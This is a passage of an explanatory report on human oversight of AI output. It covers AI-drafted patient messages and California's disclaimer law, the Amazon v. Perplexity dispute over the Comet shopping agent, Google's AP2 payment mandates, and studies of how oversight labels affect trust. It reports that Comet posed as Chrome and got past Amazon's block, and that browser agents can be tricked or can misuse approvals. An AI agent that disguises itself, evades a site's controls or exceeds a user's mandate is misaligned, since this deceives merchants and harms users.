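The way doctors edit also affects the result. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts directly for others, and for the rest told the AI what to change in its draft. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A doctor who gives instructions also needs to read the new version, and it is easy to skip that second reading.

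### What patients prefer

Patients seem to like AI-written replies to their messages. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each participant read up to three imaginary exchanges, about a medication refill, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer. The researchers varied both who wrote the reply and whom they named as its author, so some participants read an AI's reply after being told that a doctor had written it.

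Participants rated their satisfaction with AI-written replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale than with human-written ones, whatever the researchers told them about the author. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But participants were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that the author was an AI rather than a human. This difference was small in practice, with 78% satisfied with replies labelled as AI-written and 82% with those labelled as human-written. The effect of the label did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic.

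Replies with no statement about authorship did about as well as replies labelled as human-written. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise, as readers of ordinary email did in Zhu and Molnar's experiment. Reading the text closely doesn't help much. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 392 laypeople correctly identified a reply's author about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

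The survey dates from late 2023, and the people who answered were older and more educated than those who didn't, so patients today may feel differently. In an earlier and much smaller survey, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, 30 laypeople also preferred AI replies. This may be because the clinicians' replies were short, since satisfaction with those replies depended on length.

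Neither survey asked how patients would feel about a doctor who hadn't read the reply. But 893 of the Duke participants ranked five ways of disclosing the AI, and the most popular, ranked first by a third of them, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This wording is also a strong supervision cue, because it presents the doctor as the author. If Dr. T. had only glanced at the draft, it would be among the most misleading disclosures.

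### California's disclaimer, and what its absence means

Under California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, the rules for AI messages to patients depend on whether a professional has read them. BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* notes that clinics and other health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

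Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Legislators added this exemption by amendment before they passed the law (Medical Board of California, 2024). According to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024), the review has to happen before the message goes out, so reading a log of sent messages later is not enough. The EU has a comparable exception for some published text that a human has reviewed.

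Because of the exemption, a missing disclaimer is a supervision cue. If a California clinic follows the law, any medical message it sends without a disclaimer was either written by a person or read by a licensed provider. The law resembles Conduit's rule for signing approved drafts, except that clinics can't turn it off in the settings. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains that clinics risk fines and action against their licences if they break the law, and that physicians risk discipline.

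The cue distinguishes messages that a provider has opened from messages that nobody has seen, but it doesn't show how carefully the provider read them, because "read and reviewed" sets no minimum time or standard. The doctors in the simulation who read the stomach-bug draft and sent it would probably have qualified for the exemption. The child's parents would then have received dangerous advice without a disclaimer or instructions for reaching a human, though they could presumably have written back.

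The rule gives clinics a reason to have a professional open every message, which has some value. It also gives them a reason to count a quick glance as a review, since patients are slightly less satisfied when they know an AI wrote the reply. Patients can't tell a glance from a careful review, but hospitals could look for the difference in activity records like those the New York researchers used, for example by finding long medical replies that a doctor sent a few seconds after opening the draft. A regulator would need the same records to show that nobody had read a message. Such records can reveal the worst cases, but a doctor who spends two minutes on a draft may still miss a blood clot.

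### The case for signing AI drafts

Hospitals can defend the practice even if it saves little time. In Garcia's pilot, the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after reported a lower task load and less work exhaustion. The researchers at UC San Diego also argue that editing a sympathetic draft takes less mental effort than starting from a blank page. These benefits are real in a profession with high rates of burnout, but they mostly concern how clinicians feel. The studies don't rule out that clinicians feel relieved partly because they are checking less.

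Another defence is that a professional is responsible for each message, but a doctor can be responsible for a message without having checked it. Long before AI, doctors signed letters that secretaries and junior colleagues had drafted, and few patients objected. Patients who get bad advice can still see from the signature who is responsible and which board to complain to, which is far more than Shambaugh had. But a junior colleague who drafted a letter had also thought about the patient, so the letter involved some human judgement even if the senior doctor signed it without reading it.

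Doctors also make mistakes in replies they write themselves, and a doctor working without a draft might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The simulation's reported results include no comparison with doctors answering the same patients unaided. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 21 questions about the retina in which replies by specialists working with AI scored highest for quality, ahead of those by specialists alone. Replies by GPT-4 alone were about as safe as the specialists'. This is a good argument for letting doctors use drafts, although 21 questions in one specialty aren't enough to settle the matter for all of medicine.

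How much a doctor's review adds depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often doctors notice the errors. In a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented questions from cancer patients would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors based 1,000 replies on such drafts and missed 65% of the unsafe ones, the lowest rate in the simulation, about 46 unsafe replies would reach patients. The true number should be lower, because doctors in clinics can discard bad drafts.

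Newer models write better drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) used 51 messages to test two models that a hospital ran itself. Clinicians rated their replies above Epic's drafts and thought they would need less editing, but had occasional concerns about the clinical advice. Suppose a future model produced only 10 unsafe drafts in 1,000, and doctors missed nine of them because they were used to good drafts. Patients would be much safer than with the 46, but the doctor's review would have prevented one unsafe reply instead of 24. The replies would deserve more trust even though the doctor's name would be less of a reason to trust them.

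This hardly matters for a prescription refill, but it matters for the mother whose son is vomiting and thirsty. If a reply under his doctor's name says it sounds like a stomach bug, she shouldn't take that to mean a doctor has considered ketoacidosis and ruled it out. She should phone the clinic or take him to be seen.

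## How does a merchant learn whether a person approved a purchase?

An online order comes with a name, a delivery address and a card number. Merchants have long taken these details to mean that the buyer personally pressed "buy" on a page that showed the price. An AI agent can now press the button instead. Its user may have approved the order seconds earlier, or may have asked for something similar last week and forgotten about it.

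### What depends on the click

Online merchants can't see who is paying, as a cashier can, so they and the banks rely on other checks. Merchants ask for the card's security code and billing address to test whether the buyer knows them. Fraud software compares the buyer's device and internet address with those of earlier orders, and some of it also measures how a visitor types and moves the mouse. Picture puzzles keep out simple software. For some payments, the bank also asks the cardholder to confirm the amount, often in an app on their phone.

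Most of these checks are designed to detect thieves and their software, which was enough when honest customers placed their own orders. When an honest customer uses an agent, the checks can fail in two ways. An agent that runs in a data centre and fills in the form in two seconds resembles a thief's script, even if its user approved the order. If the agent runs in the user's own browser, it has the user's device, internet address and saved card, so it resembles the user even if the user is asleep. The bank's request for confirmation is more reliable because the user normally has to answer it personally, but many payments go through without one.

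Rules for disputed payments rest on the same assumption. A cardholder who denies making a payment can ask the bank to reverse it (a chargeback). For online purchases, the merchant usually bears the loss unless the bank confirmed the cardholder's identity at checkout. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence that the cardholder took part. Under Visa's rules, for example, a merchant can win some fraud disputes by pointing to two earlier, undisputed orders with matching details, including the same device or internet address. An agent in the customer's browser would produce the same match, which would show that the order came from the customer's computer but not that the customer had seen it.

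When an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer didn't choose the item, but they aren't a typical fraud victim either, because they gave the agent access to their card. The investor who had to pay for cancelling Instinct's restaurant booking was in roughly this position, and the restaurant presumably saw an ordinary booking from a real customer. Whether such a booking binds the customer depends on apparent authority, which is the authority the restaurant could reasonably believe the agent had.

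*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 framework from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is mainly about agents that deal with other agents across organisations. It also covers the erosion of the assumption "that a human is on the other side", which it describes as an important baseline for some systems. The framework sorts deployments by how much governance the parties share. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority.

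An ordinary online shop can't inspect a stranger's agent or make it follow instructions. The shop can try to keep such agents out, as Amazon has, or it can join other companies in adopting common rules, which payment companies are working on.

### Amazon and the browser that looked like Chrome

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in Assistant can find and buy products in a user's Amazon account. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that such an agent acts as the user and works through the same links, buttons and forms, so a website doesn't have to provide anything special for it. The website may therefore have no obvious sign that the agent is clicking instead of the person.

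According to a letter that a lawyer sent for Amazon on 31 October 2025 (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), Perplexity's agent Comet presented itself to Amazon's website as Google Chrome. Amazon had noticed the agent in early August and asked Perplexity to identify it, as Amazon's conditions of use require. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies had also clashed in 2024, when Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which made returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop doing this.

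Amazon argued that it needs to recognise agents to monitor them, partly because attackers can trick a browser agent into handing over its user's data. It also argued that Comet might miss a better price or delivery option. For instance, Comet didn't offer to add an item to a delivery the customer was already expecting. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

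Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to stop people from using an assistant. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes Perplexity's blog as saying that a user's AI assistant has "exactly the same permissions you have" and works only at the user's specific request. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring more about showing customers advertisements than about making shopping easy. That accusation is plausible, since an agent may skip the advertisements. Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) adds that Amazon was developing its own similar shopping tools. But Perplexity also stood to gain access to a huge shop without negotiating for it.

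Under either Amazon's or Perplexity's position, a merchant would not know whether anyone had checked an order. Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet to identify itself as an agent, which is AI disclosure. Perplexity answered that the agent acts only on request, which concerns authorisation. A user who asks for cheap headphones and then goes to lunch has made a specific request, but may not see which headphones the agent buys. An "AI agent" label would look the same whether or not the agent had asked for approval before paying.

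### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both, according to Jones Day (2026). She ordered the company to stop using agents to access Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order about a week later, before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the pause would last while the court considered Perplexity's appeal.

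On appeal, Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Ninth Circuit largely agreed and threw out the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and regarded the Assistant as a tool, so in their view the person accessing Amazon was the user.

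McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of agents criminals. They kept the ruling narrow and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. A developer's liability may therefore depend partly on how closely a user directs the agent, which the website usually can't see.

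Under this ruling, the user who went to lunch is still the person accessing Amazon's computers while the agent pays for the headphones. The court treated the user as present for the purposes of hacking law, and a merchant would be unwise to take that as evidence that the user approved the order.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents, as MLex (2026) summarised its filing. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint and now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The latest account of the case, Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (21 September 2026), reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that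 its own servers contradicted.

The change makes sense, because the appeals court had said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. But Amazon's customers have agreed to those terms too, and in a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. A retailer would presumably be reluctant to sue its customers, but shoppers who assume that the agent's developer has handled the legal issues could be mistaken.

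Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, in September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to Amazon got a message about "an unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta had said that the agent can't see people's passwords. Evidently Amazon could recognise Muse anyway, at least for now. Blocking an agent makes it more likely that a person placed each remaining order, but it also turns away customers who check every order before their agent pays.

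### Mandates instead of clicks

A merchant who wants agents' orders needs another way to learn which of them a person approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, uses digital signatures for this. Only someone with a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the signed text has changed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

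- The *shopping agent* looks for products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The *merchant* supplies the order with its prices and checks that the agent may buy these particular items.
- The *credential provider*, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment and checks that the agent may use it.
- The *merchant's payment processor* handles the payment and checks that the approval belongs to this order.
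- The *trusted surface* is the screen on which the user sees the terms and consents to them.

One company can play several or all of these roles. AP2 treats an agent as a potential attacker because a language model might garble an order or be tricked. The trusted surface must therefore run on predictable code without a language model. Otherwise, the screen could show the user one price while the agent got a signature for another. The other parties may use language models to communicate, but they must also do their checking in predictable code.

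Approval takes the form of mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy what is in the basket. A Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's order, a short code calculated from the order's text that changes if anyone alters the order. This prevents anyone from attaching an approval for one basket to another.

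A mandate can be closed, covering one exact order, or open, setting limits for an order that doesn't exist yet. In Human Present mode, the user signs the closed mandates. In Human Not Present mode, the user signs open mandates, and the agent later signs the closed ones.

### Two concert tickets, bought both ways

Suppose that Marta wants two tickets for a concert and will pay at most €180 in total. If she is available when the agent shops, the purchase follows the Human Present steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

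1. The agent finds two seats at €82 each. With a €9 booking fee, the total is €173.
2. The ticket shop signs this order, sends it to the agent and asks for a mandate.
3. The agent chooses one of Marta's cards and passes the details to the trusted surface, which shows her the seats and the €173.
4. She approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider. If everything matches, the provider issues a token, which stands in for the card details and is good only for this purchase.
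6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor then send signed receipts.

Now suppose the tickets go on sale on Friday morning, when Marta will be on a plane. On Tuesday evening, she tells the agent what she wants. The trusted surface shows her the limits: two seats at this concert, at most €180 in total, valid until Friday night. She approves them with her fingerprint, which is the last thing she has to do. Her approval produces an open Checkout Mandate for the tickets and an open Payment Mandate with the price limit. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

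On Friday, the agent gets the same €173 order from the shop and signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks that €173 is within the limit and issues a token. The shop gets the token and the Checkout Mandates, and checks that the order matches what Marta asked for. The shop doesn't need to know about the €180 limit, because agents must give each recipient only the limits it needs for its own check. This protects Marta's privacy and gives the shop less opportunity to raise its price to the most she is willing to pay.

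The shop sells the same seats at the same price in both cases, but it can verify different things.

| What the shop wants to know | Human Present | Human Not Present |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user approve this exact order? | Yes, if the signature is valid | No, the user approved limits and the agent approved the order |
| Does the order fit what the user approved? | Yes, it is identical | Yes, for the limits that the shop can see |
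| Has anything changed since the approval? | No, or the hash wouldn't match | The order hasn't changed since the agent signed it, but the user's wishes may have |
| When did the user last have to take part? | At the final order | When signing the limits, possibly days before |
| Did the user read what was on the screen? | Unknown | Unknown |

The Human Not Present column contains information that outsiders rarely get. The ticket shop can tell from the mandates that Marta was not asked about these particular seats, whereas the potter who received the email about 400 mugs can't tell whether Tom Reyes approved it. An accurate record that the final order went unapproved is more useful to a merchant than a name that implies approval.

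A merchant can also require the user to approve the exact order by returning an error called "unresolved constraint". AP2 describes this as turning a Human Not Present purchase into a Human Present one. The merchant can thus insist on the strongest form of supervision for a particular action, which the recipient of an email can't easily do. A shop might do this for every order above €500 and let the rest through. The drawback is the delay, since Marta is on a plane and the tickets may be gone by the time she lands.

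If a person is available, the merchant may not need the agent's help to confirm approval. According to AP2, an ordinary checkout can often replace the Human Present procedure, with the user approving the order directly with the merchant. The agent would do the searching, and the user would press "buy".

### What a valid signature leaves open

The user's signature may not come from the user's own key. In AP2's Trusted Agent Provider model, the company behind the agent runs the trusted surface and signs with its own key, so users don't have to set one up. The merchant relies on a list of companies it trusts to obtain the user's consent properly. But the merchant has to trust the company's claim that Marta pressed her finger to the screen, and a careless or dishonest company could produce the same signature without her.

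Even a genuine fingerprint shows only that the shopper responded to the screen. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused even a clearly dangerous command, and there is little reason to expect shoppers to read more carefully. AP2 describes verified mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties "saw", but it would be safer to call them evidence of what the trusted surface displayed. An ordinary click on "buy" never proved that anyone had read the terms either. A Human Present mandate is probably about as good as a click for showing that the user was attentive at the moment of purchase, and it is better evidence of which order the user approved.

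The agent also writes the terms that the user signs. It works out what the user wants and turns this into mandates, but version 0.2 doesn't specify how it should do so. If the café chain's agent had misread 40 mugs as 400, the trusted surface would have shown Reyes an order for 400. He would at least have had the mistake on a screen in front of him, which wasn't guaranteed with the email. If he had approved the order without looking, the potter would have had cryptographic proof that he approved 400 mugs, even though the chain wanted only 40.

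An order can also satisfy every limit and still be wrong. Marta's mandate mentions only two seats and €180, so two seats at opposite ends of the hall or behind a pillar would pass all the checks. She could set more limits, but the more she has to think of in advance, the less work the agent saves her.

The Human Not Present mode doesn't require anyone to watch the agent between Tuesday and Friday. The shop would get the same mandates whether Marta followed the agent's progress on her phone or forgot that it existed. If a friend gave her tickets on Wednesday and she did nothing about the agent, the purchase on Friday would still look valid. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, which limits how old an approval can get. A few days are enough for tickets with a known sale date, but the approval for a request such as "buy these boots if they ever drop below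 €100" might have to last for months.

An agent might also use one approval several times. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. A single merchant isn't well placed to notice a violation. If Marta's agent bought tickets from four shops at €173 each, she would owe €692, but each shop would see only one order within her limits. A credential provider that handled all four payments would be more likely to catch the violation.

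In a dispute, the purchase can be reconstructed from the mandates and receipts. If Marta denied authorising any tickets, these records would be far better evidence than a familiar device or internet address, but they would do little to resolve a complaint about the pillar. AP2 also doesn't specify how banks and card networks should use this evidence, so a merchant who checked every signature can't conclude from the protocol alone that it will keep the money.

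### Mastercard, Visa and actual use

In March 2026, Mastercard published its own scheme, Verifiable Intent, which closely resembles AP2 and was developed with Google. A chain of signatures connects the cardholder's identity and instructions to the agent's purchase. Like AP2, the scheme separates orders that the user confirms from orders that an agent places within limits.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has a narrower purpose. Agents that Visa has approved sign their requests to a merchant's website, and the signature indicates whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. This would give Amazon the identification it wanted from Comet. The signature alone wouldn't show that a person had approved the order, so a merchant would need further evidence, such as a mandate or the bank's confirmation.

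It is hard to tell from the available figures how many purchases go through any of these schemes. More than 60 organisations supported AP2 when Google announced it, but a company can support a protocol long before a customer uses it. Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, while its network handles more than 200 billion payments a year. Those numbers are a year old, and use has probably grown since.

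Browser agents may slow the adoption of mandates because they can shop without them. Comet and Muse used Amazon's ordinary website, so their developers didn't need Amazon to support a new protocol first. Developers would have a stronger reason to add mandates if many shops turned away agents that lack them. Amazon can afford to refuse orders from these agents, but a small ticket shop that refused them might lose the sale to a competitor.

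## Does news of human oversight lead people to trust the right amount?

A shop's software can check a mandate, but someone who receives an agent's email would at best see a line such as "reviewed by our purchasing team" and would have to decide how much to rely on it. The line helps only if people's trust rises when the oversight is effective and falls when there is no oversight or the reviewer approves everything unread. Higher trust alone doesn't show that the line helps, because a false one also raises trust.

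Suppose that 90% of the orders an agent emails to suppliers are correct, and that careful human review would raise this to 98% while nominal review would change nothing. If operators add a line about human review to every approved email, but only half of those emails were carefully reviewed, 94% of the orders with the line will be correct. A supplier who trusts them all to that degree will be right on average, but she will trust the nominally reviewed orders too much and the carefully reviewed ones too little. She can't do better unless operators reserve the line for emails that were carefully reviewed.

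To test directly whether news of human oversight leads people to trust the right amount, an experiment would have to vary both the label and the actual oversight. Researchers usually give everyone the same text and change only what they say about its source. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that this kind of design, common in earlier work on AI labels, measures the effect of the label but not of the actual source. It can show that a label makes people trust something more, but it can seldom show whether that extra trust is justified.

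### Better advice or only more acceptance?

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research, asks whether oversight makes AI safer or merely persuades people to trust it. Its main example compares two hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatments. One uses the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review each plan. Most patients would probably prefer the hospital where doctors review the plans. But if the AI is right for 90 patients in 100, and doctors alone are right for 80, review improves on the AI alone only if the doctors correct more of its 10 mistakes than they introduce among its 90 good plans. A doctor who fixed four mistakes but wrongly overruled five good plans would leave 89 patients with the right treatment.

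In-Mind finds limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that it makes people more willing to accept AI. For example, patients may expect the doctor to explain or change a plan, even if the doctor can do neither.

The most informative experiment is in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), because they measured both the quality of the advice and how customers responded to it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The advice covered whether to fund a particular loan and how risky it was.

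The researchers first trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans. It correctly predicted whether a borrower would default for 73% of the loans they had held back for testing. Then 27 experienced bankers, who could earn money for correct recommendations, each assessed ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases but were no more accurate. They were right about 3 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance.

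In the second stage, the researchers approached customers at two of the bank's branches in autumn 2021 and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers got €100 to invest or keep, made a decision, received advice and decided again. A draw determined who would be paid according to the results. One group of 45 got the AI's advice. Another group of 42 was told that their advice came from a banker who had worked with the AI, but it was actually the most common recommendation among the bankers, not the advice of a single banker. In both groups, seven of the ten recommendations were right.

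| Decisions compared | AI alone | Banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four loans on which both groups got identical advice | 68.3% followed it | 79.2% followed it |
| All ten loans, adjusted for differences in advice and customers | Baseline | 15.5 points higher |
| The riskier loans, adjusted in the same way | Baseline | 21.3 points higher |
| The less risky loans, adjusted in the same way | Baseline | 9.4 points higher, which could be chance |

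A third group, with 43 customers, got the banker's advice without hearing about the AI. They followed it about as often as customers who knew that the banker had used AI. This suggests that customers didn't expect a banker and an AI together to give better advice than a banker alone, and that a banker's involvement was enough to reassure them.

An online experiment with 87 participants supported this explanation. Everyone got the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a banker using one. Participants followed it in 71% of decisions when a banker was supposedly involved and in 65% when none was. The gap was only borderline significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.08), but it also appeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust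 in the adviser, because beliefs about accuracy did not explain it.

The bank's customers benefited from their extra trust. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised final payoffs by about 45%, mainly through the riskier loans. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives near-total losses heavy weight, so average earnings may have risen by much less. But the advice was good, and customers who heard that it came from an AI often ignored it, so the extra trust probably brought customers closer to the right amount.

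This was partly luck, because customers would have been reassured whether or not the banker improved the advice. Suppose the banker's name leads customers to follow the advice in 15.5 more of every 100 decisions, whether the advice is right or wrong. If 70% of the advice is right, about 11 of those extra decisions improve and 5 get worse. If only 40% is right, about 6 improve and 9 get worse. Yang and colleagues warn against applying their result to unreliable AI.

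### The same investment report from four sources

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), published in *Psychology and Marketing*, reported a very different result. In the first of its two experiments, participants read identical investment research attributed to a human, an AI whose workings were hidden, an AI under human supervision, or an AI whose workings were visible. The labels had only small effects on how credible the research seemed, and none on how people invested. Participants rated the human-supervised AI the least credible of the four.

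The report never changed, so supervision could not have improved it, and the experiment measured only acceptance. Readers could not tell from the text whether the supervisor had done anything, so the low rating doesn't mean that they had correctly spotted poor oversight.

The second experiment compared five impressions that might explain why a source seems credible. The most important was that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". So readers may care less about whether a human was involved than about whether that human did a proper job. That is sensible, but readers could get this impression from a reviewer's impressive job title as easily as from a careful review.

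The bank's customers may have reacted better to human involvement because they were in their own branch and heard that a banker had the final say over the advice. The phrase "human-supervised AI" doesn't specify who the human is or what they do. People's reactions also depend on what they would otherwise have assumed. If they expected only an AI, a banker's involvement sounds like extra care, but if they expected a human analyst, the use of AI can sound like less effort.

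In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) found some evidence of the second reaction. They showed 1,800 American investors the same forecast of a 5% return on US shares, but told them that it came from Goldman Sachs analysts, from Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or from an AI model. Investors found the analysts alone most credible and the AI alone least credible. Investors also moved their own expectations less towards the forecast when the analysts had used AI than when they hadn't.

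Medical advice shows a similar pattern. Shekar and colleagues, quoted in Glessmer (2025), found that people trusted answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but that the label "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly improve ratings. According to the study's title, people "overtrust" AI medical advice despite its low accuracy.

These results suggest that the same line in an email could have opposite effects on different readers. Suppose a café chain's order to a potter says "drafted by AI and approved by Tom Reyes". The line might make her trust the order less if she had assumed that Reyes wrote to her himself, but it might reassure her if she already knew that the chain used an agent. In either case, her reaction wouldn't depend on whether Reyes had noticed that the order said 400 mugs instead of 40.

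### What people learn from using an AI

Using an AI could correct a misleading first impression of it. In *From Input to Interaction*, Kluy, Deml and Roesler present preliminary results from 122 people without AI expertise who worked with an AI to find the odd image in a set, if there was one. Some had read that human experts were closely involved in training the AI, while others had read that it had mostly learned on its own. People who had read about the experts rated the AI as more trustworthy at first and relied on it more. The difference in ratings disappeared after participants had used the AI.

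The human involvement in this study was in training the AI, so the study doesn't show how people respond when a person checks each result. But it suggests that a description matters less once people can judge the work for themselves. Most participants could, as 90% overruled at least one of the AI's two errors, which were missing an odd image and reporting one that wasn't there. One participant reported studying the images carefully, while another "essentially just followed" the AI.

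Someone who receives an email from a stranger's agent has much less evidence of how reliable it is, because a wrong number in an order looks just like a right one. A supplier who gets an order from the same agent every week could learn how reliable the orders are, but she would be judging the agent and its supervision together. If the reviewer went on holiday, the supplier wouldn't know that her experience was out of date.

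### What people infer from an AI label

People also infer from AI labels whether a human supervised the work. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, describe an earlier study in which Altay and Gilardi labelled news headlines as AI-generated. Readers judged the labelled headlines less accurate, even when they were true or a human had written them, because they assumed AI had produced them entirely, without human oversight. An AI label can therefore mislead readers into thinking that nobody checked a text that somebody may have checked closely.

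Sahebi and colleagues' own experiment is probably the closest of these studies to the case of an agent's email. The researchers had 547 participants read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work, sent by a person called "JT". They then told participants that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to help, or that an AI had written it "without any assistance or oversight by JT". Participants judged the messages that involved AI to be less trustworthy, less authentic and less worth relying on. Yet they also thought it important for people to disclose their use of AI. None of the versions had an AI write the message and JT check it, so the experiment doesn't show how much readers value such a check.

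Schilke and Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, found the same penalty in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, including a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Trust still fell, though mentioning the review may have reduced the drop.

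Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), traces the penalty to the impression that work done with AI is less typical of how people do the job, less committed and less authentic. These are judgements about the person rather than about errors in the work, so a professor who used AI to grade fairly might still seem lazy. Glessmer quotes Schilke and Reimann as saying that people may trust a person who discloses AI use even less than an AI that does the same task alone, because it is unclear what the person contributed. That could also help explain why the supervised AI came last in the investment experiment.

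Concealing the use of AI is also risky, because trust falls further when someone else reveals it. In another of Stradi and Verdickt's experiments, 600 investors first read the forecast without a source, then found it less credible once they learned that AI was involved. But this risk matters only to operators who expect to be exposed. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) acknowledges that the penalty for disclosure may fade as AI becomes more common.

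A label that lowers trust would be useful if it lowered trust mainly in bad work. *AI disclosure dilemma*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes two experiments with over 4,000 participants who read news stories. Labeling a story "AI-generated" lowered readers' trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points whether it was true or false, so the label made them more cautious without helping them tell true stories from false ones.

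### Labels that change no minds

Other experiments find that AI labels make little difference. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written theirs, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

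On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label and 0.11 points more persuasive than those with no label. Both differences could be due to chance. Nearly 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so few had missed or doubted it. If the AI label does reduce persuasion, the effect is probably small, at most about 3 points compared with the human label.

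This contradicts the trust penalty less than it first seems to. Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person or firm, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether an argument changed people's minds. Someone can think less of a sender and still find the argument convincing. The messages were also mostly factual and about subjects on which few people had strong views, and calling the AI an "expert" may have helped persuade people.

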